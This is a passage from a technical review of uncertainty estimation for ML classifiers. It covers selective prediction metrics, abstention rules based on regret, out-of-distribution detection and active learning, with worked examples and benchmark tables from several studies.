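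Using total uncertainty instead of one of its parts also matters, sometimes more than matching the measure to the loss. On Covertype with the zero-one loss, the matching total measure gives 0.204, compared with 0.225 for its aleatoric part and 0.233 for its epistemic part. On the poker data, the total measure gives 0.156, the aleatoric part 0.236 and the epistemic part 0.193. Using only the aleatoric part on the poker data worsens the result by about five times as much as using entropy in place of the zero-one measure.

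The proposition assumes that the model's expected losses are in the right order, which they may not be if its beliefs are inaccurate. Detavernier and De Bock study an alternative to estimating uncertainty. They calculate how much a classifier's probability distribution could change before its top class changed, and they treat predictions that tolerate larger changes as more reliable. One of their scores depends on the gap in probability between the two most likely classes, multiplied by the probability of the input's features. A rare combination of features therefore lowers the score even if the classifier strongly favours one class. In tests on 14 small tabular datasets, such scores could outperform six uncertainty measures, and combining the two kinds could improve on either alone. These results don't contradict the proposition, because a classifier's probabilities can give a poor ranking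 of its actual errors.

### Finding errors, avoiding errors and calibration

Researchers often treat three goals as one: identifying a model's errors, making fewer errors by abstaining, and producing accurate probabilities. Mucsányi and colleagues compared 18 methods on all three, using ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started every method from the same pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

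Each method was scored by AUROC on how well it identified errors. Most methods were within 0.014 of the baseline, an unmodified softmax network, and newer methods did no better than deep ensembles or MC Dropout. The two evidential methods were the exceptions, scoring considerably higher.

Mucsányi and colleagues measured abstention performance by the area under the accuracy curve. Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, but only a few beat the baseline. The evidential networks lost their lead because they classified fewer images correctly. They also lost their advantage in identifying errors when the researchers required similar accuracy from all methods.

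The five photographs show how a model can get better at identifying its errors while becoming less accurate. From least to most uncertain, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the classifier also got the fourth photograph wrong, with the same uncertainty scores, both right answers would come before all three wrong ones and the AUROC would rise to 1. But accuracy would fall from 60% to 40%, and the area under the risk curve would rise from 0.197 to 0.287. AUROC measures how well each model's uncertainty scores identify its own errors, which is easier when more of those errors are obvious.

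The evidential networks' results may partly reflect how Mucsányi and colleagues chose training settings. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the AUROC on errors, which can favour settings that give up some accuracy for a better ranking.

The *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues gave similar results on the main points. It also uses ImageNet and a ResNet-50, and it rejects inputs based on total uncertainty where a method defines it. A single unmodified network was highly competitive, and both evidential methods did consistently worse. Some methods that use second-order distributions beat it, as did some that use credal sets. Hofman and colleagues take this to mean that how an ensemble is built matters more for this task than how it represents uncertainty. For an image classifier of this kind, then, the first comparison should be with the network's own top probability, which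 requires no extra computation.

Calibration requires a different statistic, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, we sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 80% are correct, and 40 predictions with 60% confidence, of which 65% are correct. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

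The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling identified errors no better than the baseline, but their ECE was far lower. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With two classes and a divisor of 2, for example, a probability of 90% becomes 75%. The top class stays the same for every input, so accuracy doesn't change. With two classes the ranking of inputs by confidence doesn't change either, and with more classes it usually changes little. Both methods used additional validation data to fit their corrections, which gave them an advantage over methods that didn't.

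How much calibration matters for abstention depends on which version of Chow's problem a team has. If the team can withhold a tenth of its predictions, it only needs to rank them well by uncertainty. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each withheld prediction, the team compares that penalty with the expected loss from answering, so its uncertainty estimates must be calibrated. For example, an overconfident model that answers whenever its confidence is at least 80% will answer some inputs on which its accuracy is below 80%, even if it ranks the inputs perfectly.

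Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether scores stay useful as image quality worsens. They added increasingly severe corruptions to ImageNet photographs until accuracy fell below 25%. The AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed, and abstention improved accuracy by more than it had on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of small images in ten classes, the AUROC declined along with accuracy. A score that detects errors well on clean images therefore may not do so on corrupted ones.

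### What the area under the curve measures

The area under a risk-coverage curve depends on both how many errors a model makes and how they rank by uncertainty score. This makes it suitable for choosing a complete system, because users want few errors in the answers they receive, but less suitable for comparing uncertainty scores, because a more accurate classifier can make up for a worse score.

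The problem disappears when accuracy is equal. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models with the same accuracy, one model's risk-coverage curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if the same is true of its ROC curve. But methods that retrain a network rarely produce the same accuracy, and even when they do, the curves may cross.

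*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) proposes subtracting the area of a perfect ranking. The remainder is the *excess area*, which is 0.197 − 0.13, or 0.067, for the original five photographs. Even a perfect ranking has some area because the model must eventually answer the inputs it gets wrong. In the paper's example, a classifier with an error rate of about 29% has a minimum area of 0.048.

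Subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, because the gap between a perfect and a random ranking also depends on the error rate. For a large test set, this gap is about 0.049 at an error rate of 5% and 0.24 at 29%. A random score on the more accurate classifier would therefore have an excess area of about 0.049, which is lower than the 0.061 for a score that closed three quarters of the gap on the less accurate classifier.

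Dividing by this gap gives a normalised area, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For the five photographs, it is 0.067/0.27, or 0.25. Normalising separates ranking from accuracy more cleanly, but it can also give a worse classifier a better score. If the fourth answer were wrong instead of right, the ranking would be perfect and the normalised area would fall to 0, even though the system would make more errors at high coverage.

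Papers also normalise for accuracy in different ways. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that two accuracy-adjusted areas ranked the methods quite differently. One had a correlation of 0.98 with the AUROC on errors, while the other, the excess area, followed the unadjusted accuracy area. An area reported as "normalised for accuracy" may therefore measure either of two different things.

The excess area also depends on which ranking counts as perfect. Putting all the errors last requires hindsight. If every photograph is a true 50/50 case, no score can predict which ones the classifier will get wrong, yet the hindsight ranking has an area of about 0.15, compared with 0.5 for any real score. The excess area then includes a penalty for chance. Paplhám and colleagues avoid this by using repeated labels to estimate the true expected loss on each input. They normalise against a ranking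 by that loss, which is the best a score could achieve without knowing the outcomes.

A further objection, from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), is that the standard, excess and normalised areas all give a very large weight to confident errors. With 1,000 inputs, the weights in the rearrangement proof make an error on the most confident prediction count almost 11 times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking. The paper compares MC Dropout on CIFAR-10 with a network that has an additional output for abstaining. The second network was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but MC Dropout scored better on the standard area because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

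Their alternative divides the number of errors among accepted inputs by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones. An error on the most confident of 1,000 predictions then counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For the zero-one loss, the new area has a simple formula:

(1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This area is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or one is wrong and has the higher confidence. The first term comes from imperfect ranking, and the second comes from the errors themselves and remains even when the ranking is perfect. A model with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 has an area of 0.044. A model with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an area of 0.066, so its better ranking doesn't make up for its additional errors.

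In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores, switching to this area changed the top three on five of six datasets, so a published ranking can depend partly on the choice of area. The loss-matching result still holds, because its proof requires only that the weights decrease from the first accepted input to the last, and the new area's weights do.

### Withholding answers only where someone could do better

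Chow's rule withholds an answer whenever an error is likely, even when no predictor could do better. Sending the blurred photograph from the introduction to an expert would achieve nothing, but an expert could easily identify the hairless cat.

Franc and Paplham propose a rule for such situations based on regret, which is the model's expected loss on an input minus that of the best possible predictor. The model incurs this regret if it answers and a fixed penalty if it abstains, so the best rule is to answer when the expected regret is at most the penalty. For a Bayesian model, the expected regret is mutual information under the log loss and the variance of the predicted mean across the model's posterior under the squared loss. Under the log loss, the rule therefore compares mutual information with the penalty, although mutual information did worse than total uncertainty in ordinary selective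 prediction.

Which of the two rules fits depends on what happens after the model abstains. If an ideal expert takes over for a fee, the total loss is the fee plus the loss that even the expert can't avoid. If the model keeps the input, the total loss is that same unavoidable loss plus the model's regret. Handing over is therefore better only if the regret exceeds the fee. Chow's rule fits the case in which the loss from abstaining is the same for every input, for example when a machine discards a doubtful part.

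Regret, like total uncertainty, depends on the loss. Paplhám and colleagues give the example of an image whose true probability of showing a cat is 0.9, while the model predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats with the log loss and 0.245 with the Brier loss. With the zero-one loss it is zero, because the model picks the most likely class.

Franc and Paplham tested their rule on synthetic data, with cubic curves as the true functions and noise that increased from left to right. They varied the size of the training set and repeated the experiment 3,000 times. They plotted the average regret on accepted inputs at every coverage to get a regret-coverage curve. Epistemic uncertainty gave the smallest area under this curve for every training set size. With few examples, total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of it was epistemic. With more data, most of the total came from noise, so rejecting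 inputs by total uncertainty excluded noisy ones even where the model had learned the curve well.

This experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests the rule in practice. Unlike a neural network, the model was given the amount of noise and the general form of the true curve, and it could calculate its posterior exactly.

Paplhám and colleagues used the repeated labels of CIFAR-10H to rank the test images by true expected loss and by regret. The two rankings were almost identical, with a typical rank correlation of 0.99. When the rankings are this similar, a score that works for one task will usually work for the other. The choice between the two rules matters more on data with many ambiguous inputs that the model has learned well.

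### Limiting risk and regret together

A team may care about both quantities. A hospital might want few errors in its automated answers and also want to avoid errors that a specialist would not have made. Paplhám and colleagues formulate this as a search for the rule that answers as many inputs as possible while average risk and average regret on those inputs stay below set limits. Their Theorem 1 shows that the best rule accepts an input when

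(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

is at most some threshold, where λ is between 1/2 and 1. Here "aleatoric" is the loss of the best possible predictor on that input and "epistemic" is the model's regret. At λ = 1/2, the score is half the total uncertainty, which gives the same ranking as Chow's rule. At λ = 1, it is the regret alone.

The range of λ follows from what each limit penalises. Each limit adds a penalty to every accepted input, and the penalty is heavier if the limit is harder to meet. The limit on risk penalises aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty equally, since both contribute to the loss, while the limit on regret penalises only epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty therefore never has a lower weight than aleatoric uncertainty, and ranking by aleatoric uncertainty alone is not optimal under any combination of limits.

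One input might have an aleatoric value of 0.40 and an epistemic value of 0.02, while another has an aleatoric value of 0.05 and an epistemic value of 0.20. The first could be a blurred image of a kind common in the training data, and the second a clear image of a kind that is rare or absent there.

| λ | Score of first input | Score of second input | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.125 | First input |
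| 0.60 | 0.172 | 0.140 | First input |
| 0.70 | 0.134 | 0.155 | Second input |
| 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.200 | Second input |

The first score is 0.40 − 0.38λ and the second is 0.05 + 0.15λ, so they are equal at λ = 0.35/0.53, or about 0.66. Answering only the first input gives a risk of 0.42 and a regret of 0.02, while answering only the second gives a risk of 0.25 and a regret of 0.20. A limit of 0.30 on risk rules out the first input, and a limit of 0.10 on regret rules out the second. With both limits in force, the system can't answer only the first input or only the second.

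The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but finding it requires knowing how risk and regret vary over the inputs. The theorem also assumes that the scores have no ties, which fails for the zero-one loss. Regret is then exactly zero wherever the model picks the most likely class, so many inputs can have scores exactly at the threshold, and the best rule may have to accept a random share of them. The two values in the formula are the true ones, but a model has only estimates. Paplhám and colleagues use a statistic they call the Pareto gap to measure how far a method's estimates fall short of the best trade-offs. If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise and fall together, changing λ barely changes which inputs the system rejects.

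## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Teams usually test a rule for withholding answers using data that resemble the training data. After deployment, the model may receive inputs unlike those data, such as images from a different hospital scanner, or a photograph of a pigeon sent to a classifier of cats and dogs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not the model answers them correctly.

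To build a benchmark, researchers train a model on one dataset, mix test images from that dataset with images from another source, and compute a score for each image. A detector flags images whose scores exceed a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of familiar images flagged by mistake but increases the number of unfamiliar images missed. The usual metric is the AUROC, with the unfamiliar images as the positive cases.

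Under *semantic shift*, the unfamiliar images show new classes, such as the pigeon. Under *covariate shift*, the correct label stays the same but the image looks different, for example because of blur or noise. Researchers also call sets of new classes near if they resemble the training classes and far if they don't.

### The best possible score

Paplhám and colleagues point out that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for this task is the density ratio *p*_ood(*x*)/*p*_id(*x*), which measures how much more common an input is in the unfamiliar source than in the familiar one. At any given false-alarm rate, no other score detects a larger share of the unfamiliar inputs.

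Suppose the training photographs come from a traffic camera in city A, and a detector has to flag photographs from other cities based on the conditions they show.

| | Day | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (training) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| City B | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Ratio of B to A | 0.14 | 2 | 8 |
| City C | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Ratio of C to A | 0.14 | 3.4 | 1 |

Flagging foggy photographs catches 40% of city B's photographs and raises false alarms on 5% of city A's, a ratio of eight to one. For night photographs, the ratio is only two to one. A detector that must limit false alarms should therefore flag fog first, then add night.

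For city C, the detector should rank night photographs first, even though fog is the rarest condition in the training data. Ranking by rarity gives an AUROC of 0.785, while ranking by the ratio gives 0.815. The best score depends on both the training data and the source of the unfamiliar inputs, so no detector can be best for every kind of unfamiliar input.

A team with examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs can estimate the ratio *r* directly by training a classifier to separate equal numbers of each. The classifier estimates the probability *r*/(1 + *r*), which ranks inputs in the same order as *r*. Usually, though, nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

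The ratio depends on neither the labels nor the prediction loss. If city A's model had to count vehicles instead of naming them, its uncertainty about each photograph would change but the ratio would not. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore only an indirect way to detect unfamiliar inputs. It helps when such inputs also make the plausible models disagree about the label, but it misses unfamiliar inputs on which the models agree and wrongly flags familiar ones on which they disagree because the label is hard to learn.

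### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this mismatch is fundamental and that better scores or larger models can't remove it. Their argument applies to any detector built on a classifier trained only on familiar data. For example, training a network to tell trucks from cars doesn't teach it what distinguishes both from a dog.

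In one experiment, a network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks was shown images of dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis method, which relies on those features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Scores based on the predicted probabilities have a different problem, which is that they can confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, so a model has good reason to be uncertain about their labels. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images from new classes, the AUROC was around 0.6. The scores can also miss unfamiliar inputs, as when a network trained on ImageNet was as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images.

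They also reject epistemic uncertainty as a remedy. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their demonstration with a Bayesian linear layer on top of fixed features, detection worsened as the training data grew, approaching that of an ordinary network.

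This argument works for a linear layer because data from one region fix the parameters that determine its predictions everywhere. It doesn't apply to every Bayesian model. In Young's example with two regions, data from the first provide no information about the second. Whether additional data from familiar regions make epistemic uncertainty useless therefore depends on how strongly the model links its predictions across regions.

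Estimating the density of the familiar data gives only one of the two densities in the ratio. Li and colleagues describe an example in which familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar data is the same at −2 and 2, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Used as a detector, it has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong density with its mean far below zero has a higher AUROC, 0.921, because it ranks larger values as more unusual, which is the correct order here.

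The same thing happened with real features. When Gaussians were fitted to a network's ImageNet features, deliberately making the fit worse by moving the covariances towards a trivial default steadily improved detection of unfamiliar images.

Some remedies train the classifier on examples of unfamiliar data. *Outlier exposure* trains it to be uncertain on a set of outliers. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most sets of new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Another remedy adds a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

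Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism. Paplhám and colleagues use it to argue that OOD detection is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty understood as regret. Hofman and colleagues use OOD detection to compare measures, but cite the criticism as a reason not to generalise from their results.

Detectors can still be useful, although the criticism shows that they aren't guaranteed to work. Li and colleagues report that detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. As part of their argument, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Because even this classifier made errors, they conclude that no method using those features could avoid them. However, a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the images that a linear one can't.

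Their advice holds in either case. A team should first decide whether it wants to detect a change in the inputs or keep predicting accurately despite it. If a model still reads scans from a new hospital correctly, flagging them all adds work without preventing errors.

### Why differences in confidence matter

Hofman and colleagues tested which of the three epistemic measures from the log, Brier and zero-one losses best detects unfamiliar images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and took the unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 (small images of other objects), Places365 (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). The table shows the AUROC, averaged over three runs.

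| Unfamiliar set | Method | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MC Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | MC Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| SVHN | MC Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
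| SVHN | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

The log measure, mutual information, is best in all nine rows. Its lead over the Brier measure is small, at most 0.013, and for the ensemble on SVHN it is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. The zero-one measure is clearly worse, by 0.037 to 0.134. Additional tests with ImageNet and a dataset of food photographs as the familiar data also favoured mutual information.

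The zero-one measure does badly because it ignores differences in confidence unless they change the predicted class. Suppose there are two classes, and five networks give one of them probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for an unfamiliar image, and 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 for a familiar one. Mutual information is about 0.070 nats for the unfamiliar image and 0.001 for the familiar one. The zero-one measure is zero for both, so it can't separate them.

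Such ties limit the AUROC. Suppose the zero-one measure is zero for 90% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones. In 36% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, both score zero, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. In another 4%, only the unfamiliar image scores zero, so the ranking is wrong. Even if the measure ranks the other 60% correctly, its AUROC is only 0.78.

The choice of measure also affects which method scores best. On SVHN, the ensemble scores higher than the Laplace approximation with mutual information (0.872 against 0.865) but clearly lower with the zero-one measure (0.776 against 0.826).

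### Corrupted images and a tuned detector

Mucsányi and colleagues used covariate shift instead of new datasets. The familiar images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions at the second of five severity levels, which reduced accuracy by 27%. For each method that produces a second-order distribution, they used the formula that worked best.

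The Mahalanobis method performed best, but it had an advantage over the others. It computes distances in several layers of the network and learns how to weight them from a validation set of familiar and unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar validation images had corruptions of severity two, the same as in the test. The method was therefore partly a classifier trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, which is the direct way to estimate the density ratio.

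The Mahalanobis method lost its lead at severity three, where deep ensembles and shallow ensembles (one shared network with several output layers) overtook it. At severities four and five it did worse than an unmodified network, even though stronger corruption made detection easier for every method. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which also fits Gaussians to a network's features but doesn't use corrupted images for tuning, came last at severity two with an AUROC of 0.675. The two methods differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that tuning accounted for much of the Mahalanobis method's success.

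Surprisingly, formulas that measure disagreement, including mutual information, were often not the best choice. At corruption severity two, the shallow ensemble was the best of the methods that produce a second-order distribution, but with mutual information it did no better than the unmodified network. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two parts of the entropy decomposition and found that the aleatoric part was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting corrupted images.

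### Reconciling the two comparisons

Mutual information was the best measure in Hofman and colleagues' study and often a poor one in Mucsányi and colleagues' study, but the results don't contradict each other because the studies compared different sets of measures. Hofman and colleagues compared three epistemic measures, so their table doesn't show whether total or aleatoric uncertainty would do better. Mucsányi and colleagues compared up to fourteen formulas, including measures of both.

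The kind of shift probably matters as well. Blur and noise remove information from an image, so all the networks may become less confident in a similar way, which raises their average entropy even if they don't disagree more. A picture of a house number can be clear, but none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes fits it. Each network still has to assign it to one of them, and nothing in the training data makes the networks pick the same one, so disagreement is a more promising signal for such images.

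The difference between the datasets is a less likely explanation, because when Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their test on CIFAR-10, scoring with mutual information again reduced the shallow ensemble's performance to the level of the unmodified network or below. A direct test would compute all fourteen formulas for the same networks on both corrupted images and new datasets. Until someone runs that test, plain entropy is worth including among the candidate scores for OOD detection, even though theory associates the task with epistemic uncertainty.

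### Near and far sets of new classes

The *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues uses ImageNet as the familiar data and images from new classes as the unfamiliar data. The near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, have classes similar to those in ImageNet. The far sets are iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, and Textures, which contains pictures of surfaces and patterns. Each method uses its own epistemic measure.

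On the far sets, several methods clearly beat a single unmodified network, which had been highly competitive in selective prediction. These included a deep ensemble of ten networks and credal relative likelihood, which produces a credal set. Credal relative likelihood starts some networks with a strong bias towards a particular class and stops training each network when it fits the data well enough compared with the best-fitting one. The networks therefore fit the training data acceptably but can differ on other inputs.

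The best methods included some that use credal sets and some that use second-order distributions, so neither representation had a clear advantage. The two evidential methods were among the worst, which fits the theoretical objection that a network can't learn a second-order distribution faithfully from ordinary labels.

An average over a far set can hide serious failures. Li and colleagues found detection close to chance on the striped pictures in Textures, one of *probly*'s two far sets. These pictures look nothing like most ImageNet classes to a person, but a detector relies on how the network represents them.

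### How the choice of unfamiliar data affects the winner

Changing the unfamiliar data doesn't always change the ranking. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on near and far sets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 for networks that estimate age from photographs of faces. For the age networks, the near set contained drawn faces, doll faces and animal faces, and the far sets contained objects and scenes. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Hofman and colleagues, mutual information was the best of the three measures on all three unfamiliar sets, although the best method was the Laplace approximation on Places365 and the ensemble on the other two.

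The choice matters more when a detector uses information about the unfamiliar data. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated the two sources, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But with one network, the directions that worked best for one set of new ImageNet-like classes made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. In the corruption benchmark, the tuned Mahalanobis method lost its lead when the severity changed by one level. A detector fitted to one unfamiliar source learns a density ratio that may be wrong for another, which explains both results.

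A team that expects a specific change, such as scans from a known new machine, can collect examples and train a detector for it. If the team can't predict the change, it should test candidate scores on several kinds of unfamiliar data and look at each result separately. An average can favour a detector that works very well on one kind but fails on the kind that later occurs.

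## Choosing which examples to label

A hospital may have 50,000 unlabelled scans and enough money for specialists to label 2,000 of them. Active learning uses the model to choose which ones. The team trains a model on a small labelled set, scores every unlabelled example, buys labels for the highest-scoring ones and retrains the model on the larger set, repeating the process until the budget runs out. This requires a score that predicts how labelling an example will change the model when it is retrained, while selective prediction and OOD detection only require a score that describes a single input.

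Benchmarks usually record the retrained model's test accuracy after every round and average the results, which favors scoring rules that help early. A scoring rule is worth using only if it beats random choice with the same network. When Paplhám and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 images at random, accuracy rose from 59.0% with 2,000 labels to 86.3% with 10,000, and averaged 77.6% over nine rounds.

### Lower loss or more information

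One goal of active learning is to minimize the expected loss after retraining. If the team buys a single label, the best choice for this goal is the example with the largest *expected error reduction*, a rule Roy and McCallum published in 2001. Expected error reduction is the model's current average loss minus its expected average loss after retraining with the new label. Suppose the current loss is 0.500 and a photograph has a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog. Retraining would reduce the loss to 0.496 if the label is "cat" and to 0.480 if it is "dog". The expected loss is then 0.7 × 0.496 + 0.3 × 0.480, or about 0.491, so the expected error reduction is about 0.009.

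Nobody can compute this exactly for a neural network. With 49,000 images in the pool and ten classes, choosing one image to label would take 490,000 training runs, and the true label probabilities are unknown. Roy and McCallum used the model's own probabilities instead, and treated the pool as a sample of future inputs. Choosing many images is harder still, because the value of each label depends on the others. The usual shortcut is to pick the best single image, label it, retrain and repeat, which doesn't always produce the best set.

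The other goal is to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters, which a Bayesian model treats as uncertain. The best single label is then the one with the highest mutual information with the parameters. This rule is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), and it uses the same formula as the epistemic measure from the log loss. It requires only a set of differing predictions and no retraining.

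BALD accounts for noise when it scores how informative a label would be. In a regression model with Gaussian noise, the score is ½ ln(1 + *v*/*s*), where *v* is the variance of the predicted mean across plausible models and *s* is the variance of the noise. Suppose two inputs both have a *v* of 1, and so the same expected regret under squared loss. If the noise variance is 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, their BALD scores are 0.35 and 1.20 nats. The second label is more informative because it is closer to the true mean on average.

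The guarantee for BALD covers one label in one round, but teams usually label examples in batches. Suppose the pool contains 100 photographs of hairless cats, and a model is certain that they all belong to the same class but considers "cat" and "dog" equally likely. Each photograph has a BALD score of 1 bit, the highest possible with two classes. Labeling one would reveal the class of all 100, but a rule that selects the 100 highest-scoring examples would select every one of them.

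### Why a large regret is not enough

Regret, the model's excess loss over the best possible predictor, is closely related to expected error reduction. The best predictor's loss doesn't depend on the training set, so when the model's loss falls, its regret falls by the same amount. But expected error reduction averages this fall over all the inputs the model will face, while the regret on one input measures only the current model's excess loss on that input.

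Suppose photographs of hairless cats make up 0.1% of photographs, and the model's regret on each is 0.60 nats. Night photographs make up 20%, with a regret of 0.05 nats each. Assume that a label only affects predictions for photographs of the same kind. If one label removes all the regret on hairless cats, the average regret falls by 0.001 × 0.60, or 0.0006 nats. If one label removes a tenth of the regret on night photographs, the average falls by 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.001 nats. The night photograph is therefore the better one to label, even though the model's regret on it is a twelfth as large.

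Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which every ideal score has an exact formula. They trained a model on 50 points and used each score to select a fifth of the inputs. The true regret, BALD and expected error reduction gave quite different selections. For any two of these scores, at most 35% of the inputs in either selection were in both.

### Simple rules and conflicting benchmarks

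Several older labelling rules use only the average prediction. Margin sampling picks the examples with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities, least-confidence sampling picks those with the lowest top probability, and entropy sampling picks those with the highest entropy. Given average predictions of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), margin sampling picks the first, while the other two rules pick the second. All three rules measure total uncertainty, so they don't distinguish the blurred photograph from the hairless cat. If epistemic uncertainty is what matters for learning, they probably waste labels on ambiguous examples.

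Hofman and colleagues, who compared measures from the log, Brier and zero-one losses, argue for using epistemic uncertainty to choose examples. They tested the three epistemic measures on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing pictures) and four sets of medical images. They used small networks with MC Dropout, added between 100 and 1,000 labels per round for 50 rounds, and ran each experiment three times. The zero-one measure made the best use of the labels on MNIST and two of the medical sets, and also did well on the other three datasets.

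Their explanation is that a label helps most when plausible models disagree about the class, whereas mutual information also responds to differences in confidence. But they describe no comparison with margin sampling, total uncertainty or random choice. The experiment therefore shows which of three epistemic measures works best, but not whether epistemic uncertainty is the right kind to use.

The *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues tests each method with its own uncertainty measure, and then tests the same model with random choice, margin sampling and least-confidence sampling. It uses a small fully connected network on two tabular datasets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every experiment starts with 1,000 labels and adds 1,000 per round, for ten rounds on the tabular data and nine on CIFAR-10.

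On the tabular data, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most did not beat the same network with randomly chosen examples. The strongest methods were calibration methods, which adjust a single network's probabilities and don't represent epistemic uncertainty. Within the same method, selecting examples by total uncertainty consistently did better than selecting them by epistemic uncertainty.

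On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles and two related methods that produce credal sets clearly beat the ordinary network with margin sampling. But they matched it even when they chose examples at random, so most of their advantage came from better predictions. Two single-network methods came close to the ensembles. Total uncertainty was again at least as good as epistemic uncertainty, and margin sampling was the best selection rule.

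### Reconciling the results

The two studies are compatible because the zero-one measure can be the best epistemic measure and still perform worse than total uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues ran both comparisons on CIFAR-10, using the *probly* software and 1,000 labels per round. The table shows the average test accuracy over nine rounds for four of their methods. The dropout rate is the share of units that MC Dropout switches off.

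| Method | Mutual information | Brier epistemic | Zero-one epistemic | Zero-one total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| MC Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.777 | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Laplace | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.782 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.834 | 0.831 |

The zero-one measure is the best epistemic measure in every row. It was also the best for seven of the nine methods in the experiment whose epistemic estimate depends on the loss. With MC Dropout, the method in the original study, total uncertainty does even better. But most of these gaps are small. For mutual information, the standard deviation between runs was 0.011 for MC Dropout at the higher rate and 0.012 for the Laplace approximation.

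The choice of method can matter much more than the choice of measure. The deep ensemble scored between 0.823 and 0.834 with all nine measures (total, aleatoric and epistemic for each of the three losses). A variational Bayesian network, which learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight, scored between 0.606 and 0.624, far below the 0.776 that an ordinary network scored with randomly chosen examples. The measure does matter for some methods, such as DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of units and scored between 0.755 and 0.811 depending on the measure.

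A good active-learning result is weak evidence of a good uncertainty estimate. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 selection rules that all retrained the same kind of network. Under the log loss, rules with higher average accuracy tended to produce models with lower average regret, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The correlation between average accuracy and how well an epistemic estimate ranked the inputs by regret was only 0.17.

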